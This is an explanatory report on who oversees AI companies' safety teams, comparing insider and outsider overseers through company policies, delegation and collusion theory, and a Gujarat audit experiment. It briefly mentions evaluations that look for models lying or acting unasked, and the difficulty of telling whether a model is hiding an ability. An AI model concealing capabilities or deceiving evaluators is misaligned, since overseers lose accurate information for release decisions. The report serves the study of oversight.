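# Insider and outsider oversight of AI companies' safety teams

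## Who oversees a safety team, and what it takes to overrule resistance

A safety team at an AI company assesses the risks of the company's models and tries to reduce them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both have such staff and have published rules on who reviews the teams' work. This review matters because a safety team seldom has the authority to act on its own findings. If it concludes that a new model gives too much help with biological weapons, for example, someone else decides whether to delay the launch.

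An overseer is a person or body that reviews a safety team's work and may be able to change it. An insider is an overseer who is employed by the company or belongs to its management. An outsider does not work for the company and answers to someone else, such as a nonprofit's board or a government. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or longer, with some of an employee's access. They have become common enough to need their own name since the two companies pledged in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators.

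Most of a safety team's work is evaluation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, researchers typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure the model's ability in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. The team then adds safeguards, tests again and passes the results to whoever decides on release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model counts as "High" risk in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The company may release such a model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Most disputes about oversight are about who should judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

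A safety reform is a change to how a company tests, staffs, reports or decides on safety, such as a longer testing period or a compulsory outside review. Resistance can mean refusing the reform, delaying it or weakening it. An overseer overrides resistance by getting the reform carried out anyway, through an order, a veto, publicity or law.

### The people who can stand over the team

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the model goes ahead. After that decision, the report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only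 when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other developers' models pose anyway.

OpenAI has a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in place of an officer like Anthropic's. Its members are company leaders from several departments, who read the test results and recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate can reject the advice or decide without the group, which, as OpenAI puts it, cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision.

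Outsiders gain access by contract or by law. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. A contracted assessor sees what the company agrees to show. When METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A year later, six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

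Regulators are outsiders, but they don't need a company's consent to oversee it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of a California statute and a European Union code of practice. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its culture put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

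| Overseer | Employer | Access | Power | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The company | In principle, everything | Makes or shares the final decision on release; controls money and staff | The board |
| Safety officer (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer) | The company | Full risk reports and staff complaints | Approves releases together with the chief executive; oversees resources for safety | The company, as with other staff |
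| Internal committee (OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group) | The company | Test results and reports on safeguards | Recommends, but cannot block | Company leaders, who appoint members for one year at a time |
| Non-executive director | None at the company; often a job elsewhere | What management sends the board, plus what the board demands | With a board majority, can reverse decisions and dismiss the chief executive | Whoever elects the director: shareholders or, for most seats at Anthropic, the trust |
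| Trust (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust) | None at the company | Regular briefings and risk reports | Elects and removes most directors; approves the choice of outside reviewers | The trust's own rules govern this |
| Contracted assessor | An outside organisation | The models, papers and interviews the company agrees to | Advises; may publish, in some cases only with the company's approval | The outside organisation; the company can also decline to hire it again |
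| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation | A desk and many internal systems, with exceptions | Advises and publishes, subject to redactions | The outside organisation; the company can also decline to renew access |
| Regulator | A government | What the law obliges the company to disclose and what courts order | Investigates, sues and seeks penalties | The government or the voters, never the company |

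Formal powers are weak evidence of what happens when a launch is at stake. OpenAI's board used the strongest power in the table when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

### Who resists, and why

Executives resist when a reform threatens a launch date. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but got only four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, NPR reported. An evaluator who asks for the other 16 days is asking an executive to hold back a finished product while rivals catch up. More technical skill would not help much, because the executive already understands the request. The overseer needs some way to impose consequences for refusal,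 such as a vote on the board, a statute or an audience.

Product and research groups have a different reason to resist, since safety work uses engineers and computing time they want. Anthropic acknowledges that work towards its safety goals sometimes demands sacrifices from other departments and can run "at cross-purposes" with its short-term business goals. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). The chief executive may be the best overseer available in such disputes, because that person controls both sides' budgets. An outsider can publicly report that a team is understaffed but cannot assign engineers to it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that the company commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. That would at least give outsiders a figure to check.

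A safety team that has spent months building a test has a stake in the test being good. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. Without such techniques, a capable model can look harmless. Anthropic judged that this lapse and three others posed minimal risk, and it published them on its website (Anthropic, 2026). That judgment may well have been right, but the company was assessing its own tests, and nobody without the relevant skill could have told whether the judgment was sound or defensive.

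Only someone who can rerun or redesign the tests can settle that sort of disagreement. One of OpenAI's November 2026 agreements is of this type. Under it, the research nonprofit Transluce is to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, describes the terms.

An overseer who is effective in one of these disputes can be ineffective in another. A chief executive can quickly take computing time from a research group, but is also the person most likely to defend the launch date. A director with no technical training can vote for a month's delay, but has to take the safety team's word that its tests work. A METR researcher might find the flaw in the test within a week, but would have no authority to order anyone to act on it. Whether insiders or outsiders oversee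 better therefore depends on whose resistance they face.

### Seeing, reporting, publishing, stopping, replacing

It also helps to split "power" into parts, because few overseers hold all of them.

Overseers need information before they can overrule resistance, and companies limit what they can see. METR's staff at Anthropic are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. At OpenAI, the new assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and some may hold substantive conversations only with pre-approved employees unless they involve the company. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees are the ones who "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors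 can ask to speak to others.

How a safety finding reaches someone with authority matters as much as the finding itself. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that OpenAI's oversight is circular, because the board is supposed to check the chief executive but relies for its knowledge of risks on groups whose members the chief executive appoints. Caputo was describing an earlier version of OpenAI's framework, but under the 2025 version company leaders still appoint the members, and to one-year terms as before. At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, the recipients must include a board member.

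Publishing is a separate power, and companies have bargained hard over it. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, Reuters reported. Those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two do not, but Anthropic has a contractual right to remove certain material from their reports, and they may say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, cannot publish what it learns from employees in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined, according to terms quoted by thezvi.

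Chief executives, Anthropic's safety officer and, above them, boards can stop a release. The reported terms for METR, Apollo and the other assessors do not include that power. An assessor who wants a launch delayed has to persuade someone who can stop it, or publish and hope that customers, staff or a government will apply pressure.

The power to replace people is the least visible of the five and perhaps the strongest, since whoever holds it can change the other four. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which evaluated catastrophic risks, and moved senior members elsewhere. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each area of risk now reported to a head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). On either account, management can reorganize the team that warns it about risks.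 Anthropic's trust has this power indirectly. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

### Loyalty, expertise and independence

People can be loyal to a person, a company or a mission, so calling someone loyal means little without saying to whom or what. A safety officer who delays a launch may be disloyal to the chief executive but loyal to the company's stated mission. Whether the officer is being loyal to the company itself may depend on how the product turns out. An employee who takes a warning to the newspapers may be acting out of loyalty to the public.

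Expertise is the technical skill and inside knowledge needed to judge safety work. Someone can have one without the other. An excellent outside researcher, for example, may not know which training run went wrong last spring. Independence means not depending on the overseen company for pay, career, access or permission to publish, and an overseer can be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need their fees. But it has also disclosed that free use of the companies' products and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship", and that some of its staff have close personal ties to company employees.

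Those ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who worked in nuclear safety before evaluating AI for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. The danger is capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of those being overseen. Shared lunches and a wish to keep one's access would be enough to cause it, even without bribery.

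Anthropic has named four conditions for an outside evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Companies also ask outsiders for a narrow form of loyalty, which is not among the four, because they fear that embedded staff will carry secrets to rivals. Proposals under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving at two companies at once, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies also choose their evaluators, although Anthropic's trust has had to approve the reviewers of its risk reports since April 2026.

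### Overseers who fit neither label

Non-executive directors are the hardest to classify as insiders or outsiders. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They are outsiders in that neither works for Anthropic, and a quarrel with its chief executive would not end their main careers. But they are also legally members of the body that governs the company, and they have a vote that no visiting evaluator has.

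Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors, including non-executives, must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated mission. Non-executive directors have limited knowledge of the company because they rely on meetings and what others have written, which leaves them exposed to the circle that Caputo described. If one of them forces through a reform, the credit belongs partly to their outside employment and partly to their legal power as an insider, so the case isn't a plain win for outsiders.

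Commercial ties also blur the line between outside and inside oversight. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator, while another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is one of OpenAI's four assessors, but the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's staff don't work for OpenAI, but their role looks more like consulting for the safety team than checking it.

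### What would count as evidence

A case can show that one kind of overseer works better only if the reform first met real resistance. A reform everybody wanted is no evidence about the overseers. The reform also has to last. If SecureBio got 20 days for the next model and four for the one after, that should not count as an override. The overseer also has to have caused the reform, which is difficult to establish without similar companies, or similar periods at one company, under different overseers, ideally assigned by lottery. Finally, the overseer has to have been right. An overseer can also force a team to adopt a worse test, and only later incidents or an independent retest can reveal the mistake.

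Public records are likely to mislead about how much influence insiders and outsiders have. An insider who talks an executive out of a bad launch usually leaves no public record, while an outsider's critical report is visible even if it changes nothing. Companies also pick their own assessors, so a firm that reforms after letting in a demanding one may already have been more willing to reform.

AI companies cannot yet supply much of this evidence because their first embedded evaluators arrived only in autumn 2026. Auditing, aviation and banking have decades of it, but their inspectors can usually check a company against settled standards, and AI has few of those. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient. Findings from the older industries should therefore apply fairly well to disputes about launch dates and budgets,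 which look much the same in any business, but less well to disputes about whether a safety team's tests are adequate.

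## What economic and political theory says about choosing an overseer

Economists and political scientists have long studied how someone who lacks time or knowledge should choose another person to make decisions or keep watch for them. In their models, a principal, such as a board of directors or a legislature, wants a good outcome, and an agent does the work. Some models add a supervisor, who reports to the principal on the agent. At an AI company, the agent might be the safety team or the chief executive, the supervisor is the overseer, and the principal is whoever should choose the overseer. Nobody designed these models for AI companies, and their conclusions, which are deduced from simple assumptions, apply only where those assumptions roughly hold.

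### Appointing an ally

According to the ally principle, a principal should appoint the candidate whose aims are closest to its own. If two candidates know the same things, the one who shares the principal's aims will more often make the decisions the principal would have made. A board that cared about safe releases would therefore look for someone who weighs safety against revenue as the board does. The source of that person's salary would matter only if it changed their aims.

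A main theme of *Theories of Delegation*, a survey by Hammond, Glazer and Bendor (2001), is when a rational boss should follow this rule. The rule assumes that the candidates differ only in their aims. They seldom do, and the rule can fail even when they do. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) studies a principal who faces a limited number of possible situations instead of a continuous range. When the agent's bias is moderate, a slightly closer ally can be the worse choice, and the principal prefers an amateur to an expert. As the number of situations grows, the best delegation rules approach those of older models with a continuous range. The exception may still matter for AI releases, where the choice is often between a few options such as holding a model back, restricting it or launching it.

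The ally principle can also fail because a principal usually hands authority to an institution rather than one person. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* contains a model in which hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the principle. This could happen, for instance, if a company's staff pull every decision some way towards faster release. A head of safety who leans equally far towards caution may then serve the board better than one who agrees with it exactly.

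A principal may also have reason to distrust its own future judgement. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a society can gain from a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because a banker who shared the public's preferences would give in to the temptation to inflate. A board that expects to relax its standards on launch day has a similar reason to appoint an overseer stricter than itself.

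### Letting a biased expert decide

The usual choice is between a knowledgeable person with somewhat different aims and an uninformed one with the right aims. In a standard example, the right decision about a new model is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means holding the model back and 1 means releasing it without restrictions. Every number is equally likely to be right, and the harm from a mistake is the square of its size.

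Suppose the right decision is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the loss is the square of the error. An insider knows the number but always prefers one higher by b, perhaps because they own shares in the company. If the insider decides alone, the loss is b². An outsider with no bias and no knowledge does best by always choosing 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With b = 0.1, the insider's loss is 0.01, roughly an eighth of the outsider's. The outsider is the better choice only when b exceeds about 0.289, more than a quarter of the scale.

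The board could also keep the decision and ask the insider for advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver with different aims, who then acts. The sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. An exact report would not be credible, because the insider would add 0.1 to any figure the board was going to take at face value, and the board knows this.

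At b = 0.1 the insider can credibly send only two messages, "low" when the right answer is at most 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The board responds by choosing the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An insider who knows that the right answer is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two decisions, and so is indifferent between the messages. Below 0.3 the insider prefers to send "low" and above it "high", so the messages are honest but imprecise. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which is much lower than the loss without advice but about three times the loss from letting the insider decide.

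| Insider's bias (b) | Insider decides | Insider only advises | Ignorant outsider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The row for 0.27 looks odd because once b reaches 0.25, the board should not believe anything the insider says, yet up to 0.289 it still does better by handing over the decision. Dessein (2002) proved a general version of this result in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. A principal should delegate to a better-informed agent, rather than merely consult one, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, partly because an expert who fears a veto adjusts the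 proposal towards what will pass, so the proposal reveals less of what the expert knows.

Several of this argument's assumptions are doubtful for an AI company. If they hold, it is a strong case for choosing insiders and leaving them alone.

Unlike the outsider in the example, real outsiders know something. If an unbiased outsider can tell which half of the scale the right answer lies in, the loss drops to 0.021. If the outsider can tell which third, it drops to 0.009, slightly better than the insider with b = 0.1. An outsider can therefore have less expertise than the insider and still do better, and the larger the insider's bias, the less expertise the outsider needs.

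The insider's bias, b, is also unknown. Because losses grow with the square of the error, uncertainty about a person's bias raises the expected loss from choosing them. An insider with a known bias of 0.25 produces a loss of 0.063. If the insider is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.5, the average bias is the same but the expected loss doubles to 0.125, which is worse than deciding with no information. A board that cannot tell a committed safety officer from a compliant one should therefore be warier of insiders than the table suggests.

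Dessein's model assumes that the expert already has the knowledge, but a safety team has to decide which tests to run. Deimen and Szalay (2017) showed that Dessein's result can reverse when experts choose what to learn. Experts who will make the decision themselves gather information that serves their own interests. If they must instead persuade somebody else, they know that the listener will discount self-serving research, so in some settings they gather information that is equally useful to both sides. Consulting them then works better than delegating to them. This seems to fit safety evaluations well, since much of the argument there is over what to test.

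The last difficulty is that an overseer may have no direct contact with the informed expert. Pinghan Liang modelled a minister who can reach the expert only through a go-between, and found that delegating to the go-between lacks the advantage Dessein had found in delegation. In the circle that Caputo described at OpenAI, the board is in the minister's position.

### When the overseer covers for the team

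The discussion so far has taken the insider's bias as given. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published as an article the next year, examines where that bias might come from. It describes a principal, a supervisor and an agent. Its running example is a production engineer who checks samples of a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, honest reports are easy to get. The principal pays the engineer a flat wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker according to the report.

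Once the engineer and the worker can trade favours that the principal cannot see, the engineer has a reason to report falsely. A report of many faults would cost the worker money, so the worker will offer the engineer something for a false report, and the two can split the gain. In Tirole's extreme case, where the principal observes only that the goods arrived, the principal would not hire a supervisor at any wage.

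The favours are rarely cash, because cash leaves evidence. Tirole's examples include a foreman whose workers avoid trouble on the shop floor, officials who later take jobs with the defence contractors they dealt with, and mutual affection and respect. The longer the two sides work together, the easier it is to sustain such an understanding. Tirole concluded that organisations may want to keep these relationships short, and that this partly explains why they use consultants, independent auditors and civil servants who change posts. An embedded evaluator learns more by staying longer but, on this theory, also becomes easier to capture.

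*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) gives a simpler version that shows how expertise and independence combine. The agent can keep an amount U by hiding something, and the supervisor finds proof of it with probability p. A favour that costs the agent one unit is worth only k units to the supervisor, where k is at most 1, because secret favours are awkward to arrange. To get an honest report, the principal must reward the supervisor with at least kU, the most that the agent's favours could be worth to the supervisor. If output stays the same, employing the supervisor saves the principal p × (1 − k) × U, before wages.

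This formula multiplies expertise, measured by p, by independence, measured by 1 − k. With U = 100 and invented values for p and k, an insider who finds the problem 80% of the time but is easy to win over (k = 0.9) is worth 8. An outsider who finds it 30% of the time and is hard to win over (k = 0.1) is worth 27. Protected tenure, or a reporting line that bypasses the chief executive, might make the insider moderately hard to win over (k = 0.5). The insider would then be worth 40, more than the outsider.

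*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993), the best-known comparison of the two types, models an internal auditor who costs nothing but may collude with the manager and an external auditor who costs money but never colludes. Neither deters misconduct unless the auditor has good information and the manager has a lot to lose. When both conditions hold, the choice depends on cost. The principal can rely on the internal auditor alone if a modest reward keeps that auditor honest, or on the external auditor alone if outside audits are cheap. Between these cases, the best contract may use both, with the internal auditor always at work and the external auditor sent in at random.

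Random checks are attractive because even infrequent ones can deter cover-ups. Suppose an internal auditor would gain 10 from covering up a problem and lose 100 if exposed. If outside audits never miss a cover-up, holding them slightly more than one time in ten makes covering up unprofitable. Harsher penalties for the manager are less useful than they look. Kofman and Lawarrée found that they raise the bribe the manager is willing to pay, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

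It is a large assumption that an external auditor never colludes, and Kofman and Lawarrée dropped it in a later paper, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), where both supervisors can be bribed. The principal sends them in together, punishes one who lies while the other tells the truth, and rewards the one who exposed the lie. If the manager has 100 to protect, the most each supervisor can expect in bribes is 50. A punishment and a reward of just over 50 each are then enough to make both report honestly.

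However, the two supervisors must not be able to talk to each other, and according to the paper, collusion is also more likely if the game repeats. Evaluators of AI models meet constantly and expect to keep doing so. The paper's model also requires that both supervisors see the truth without error and can prove it, so that a disagreement exposes a liar. But two honest evaluators can easily disagree about whether an AI model is hiding an ability. Sending several assessors into one company is probably still worthwhile, but more for catching mistakes than dishonesty.

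Whether a supervisor can prove its findings matters throughout this literature. Tirole's later results on the value of a supervisor depend on "hard" information, such as the log of a test, which the supervisor can hide but not forge. A judgement that a safeguard is probably good enough is "soft" information. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, showed that a supervisor can be worth having even when its information is soft. This is somewhat reassuring for AI companies, where many of the disputed findings are judgements.

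A supervisor can also help an agent without misreporting anything, by agreeing in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) examines such deals and finds that the principal can ignore them if supervision costs little and is likely to turn something up. Safety evaluations often meet neither condition, and skipping a test leaves no false report for anyone to discover.

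In all these papers, someone other than the supervised party pays for the overseer and decides when to send one. The case for supervision weakens when that person has less control. In *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) showed that if a principal cannot commit to audits in advance, an auditor who is easily compromised can be useless, even when penalties for fraud are very stiff. They derived a demand for independent external auditing from this result. Ho and Mallick (2015) proposed that the client pay part of the auditor's fee directly and the rest through a third party, such as the US audit regulator. In their model, the client then offers no bribe, and the total fee is no higher than it would be without bribery. A similar arrangement could pay AI evaluators that, unlike METR, need the companies' money.

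### Why managers confide in friendly boards

An independent overseer may be harder to corrupt but may also learn less. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira made this argument about company boards in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and it needs the same information for both jobs. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. A more independent board will interfere more, so the chief executive tells it less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

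In a hypothetical example, a chief executive gains 10 from a board's good advice and loses 40 when the board overrules a plan. If the board overrules one in five well-documented plans, the expected loss is 8, so the chief executive will confide in it. If it overrules half of them, the expected loss is 20, so the chief executive will tell it nothing. The stricter board then has to guess, and may correct fewer mistakes than the friendlier board would have.

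Dessein's paper also shows that the principal sometimes does best by handing control to an intermediary whose aims lie between those of the principal and the expert, because the expert will be more candid with someone whose aims are closer to their own. A safety officer whom the researchers trust could be such an intermediary.

The argument assumes that the manager is free to withhold information. It is much weaker if a law compels disclosure, or if the overseer can read the internal systems directly, as METR's staff at Anthropic can to a large extent. The argument also suggests separating the job of advising from the job of judging. An outsider who helps a safety team improve its tests and later publishes a verdict on them has the same double role as the board, and the team may withhold information for the same reason. Testing whether friendlier boards learn more and do better requires data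 on real companies.

### Having the right to decide and actually deciding

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished the right to decide from effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which project is best. If the boss finds out, the boss picks the project, and otherwise the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal as long as their interests are reasonably close. If a board learns enough to form its own view on one decision in five, its subordinates control the other four, even if the company's rules give the board the right to make them all.

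This is especially likely when the answer is yes or no. If launching a model is right whenever the number on the scale from 0 to 1 is above 0.5, an adviser who is too keen might recommend launching whenever it is above 0.4. The number then averages 0.7 when the adviser recommends launching and 0.2 when the adviser recommends waiting. A chief executive who knows nothing else should follow the advice in both cases, so the adviser in effect makes the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might be in this position on technical questions, though not when the chief executive has strong views about the launch date.

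Aghion and Tirole listed overwork and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. Both are normal in the days before a launch. They also found that close supervision gives subordinates less reason to investigate, because they expect the boss to investigate and overrule them. A more active overseer may therefore end up with a safety team that investigates less.

Bosses sometimes keep decisions they should delegate. Dessein and Holden (2021) modelled people who enjoy making decisions for their own sake, and found that they hoard decisions especially at the top of a hierarchy. Extra layers can still be useful. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, showed that an uninformed principal can get better work out of an agent by hiring overseers in between, even when learning anything takes those overseers effort. The benefit depends heavily on the length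 of the chain, and Anthropic's, from the staff up to the trust, is already fairly long.

### Why a ruler might prefer a mediocre aide

Most of these models describe what a principal should do to get good decisions, but *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models what a ruler will do to stay in power. A competent vizier is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed, and so is better placed to betray the ruler at the right moment. The ruler can't prevent this by promising greater future rewards than the plotters do, because an overthrown ruler can't deliver them. Weak rulers therefore choose loyal but mediocre viziers, and only secure rulers can risk appointing competent ones.

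A safety officer can't seize an AI company, but a competent one knows which findings would most alarm the board, a regulator or a newspaper. A chief executive who fears dismissal therefore has some reason to prefer an officer who wouldn't recognize those findings or wouldn't disclose them. OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, which showed that this fear can be realistic. Loyalty in this model means loyalty to a person, so an officer devoted to the company's mission could be the riskiest choice for the chief executive even if that officer is the best choice for the public.

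The comparison is loose, since chief executives face boards and courts, and a reputation for hiring weak people hurts their job prospects. It still bears on who should appoint the overseer. If the chief executive does, the ally principle works in the chief executive's favour, and the more closely the overseer's preferences match the chief executive's, the worse the oversight of the chief executive.

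### Seeing, reporting and prevailing

A simple formula combines these trade-offs. The chance that an overseer corrects a real problem is the chance of seeing it, times the chance of reporting it once seen, times the chance of getting it corrected once reported. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Overseer | Sees the problem | Reports it | Prevails | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
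| Insider | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Visiting outsider | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Embedded evaluator | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.19 |

The insider and the embedded evaluator have nearly equal totals, and a small change in any number would reverse their order. If the dispute is over a launch date and the insider's chance of prevailing falls to 0.2, the insider's total drops to 0.08, below even the visiting outsider's. The calculation is more useful for showing which improvements would help most than for ranking overseers. Raising the visiting outsider's chance of reporting from 0.9 to 1 adds about 0.01 to the total, while doubling what that outsider can see adds 0.11.

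Cooperation could beat all three. If an insider passed on everything to an outsider, who reported it to a board that acted half the time, the chance would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.36. That assumes the insider feels free to talk to the outsider, so the limits on assessors' conversations with OpenAI staff matter. The calculation also covers only real problems and includes no penalty for false alarms.

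The models largely omit two influences on these numbers. One is publicity. Tirole's supervisor and both of Kofman and Lawarrée's auditors report only to the principal, whereas an outside evaluator may be able to publish its findings. Publication should raise the chance of prevailing, since customers, investors and governments can punish a company that ignores a public warning. It could also lower the chance of seeing, if companies show less to people who publish, much as chief executives tell less to unfriendly boards.

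An overseer may also go easy on a company because it wants to be invited back. In the collusion models, the principal hires the supervisor, whereas an AI company generally decides whether its own assessors may return. Even an assessor who cares only about safety might play down a minor flaw this year in order to be inside the company when a serious one appears. That could be the right decision, but the company's board and the public could not tell it apart from capture.

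## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors, examiners and boards

The best measurement of how lenient overseers become when they hope to be rehired comes from Gujarat, India, where a 1996 High Court order required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

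### Changing who hires the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

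Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever the report contained. Staff of engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this kind, remeasured a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the auditors whose figures best matched these repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

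Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust in chimney gases, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have attracted more attention. Many auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit and proper sampling at a textile plant cost about 40,000.

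| Soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In independent re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut such readings by about 80%. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. J-PAL, the research centre to which the four economists belong, reports this as a 28% fall in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

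The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. They improved most because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants slightly over it. Honest reports changed behaviour only where the plant risked a severe penalty. An AI evaluator should expect its reports to have less effect if they go to nobody with the power to penalise the company.

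Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The terms of the job therefore affected honesty a good deal, and the results were not simply due to the experiment attracting more honest auditors. A board choosing an assessor may learn more from the contract than from the assessor's reputation.

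The four changes came as one package, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus may have had an effect of its own. Auditors who had recently been through a re-check also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, though Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and if plants could still choose their auditors, lenient ones would still win business. The Gujarat experiment is therefore not proof that paying AI evaluators from a common pool would work by itself.

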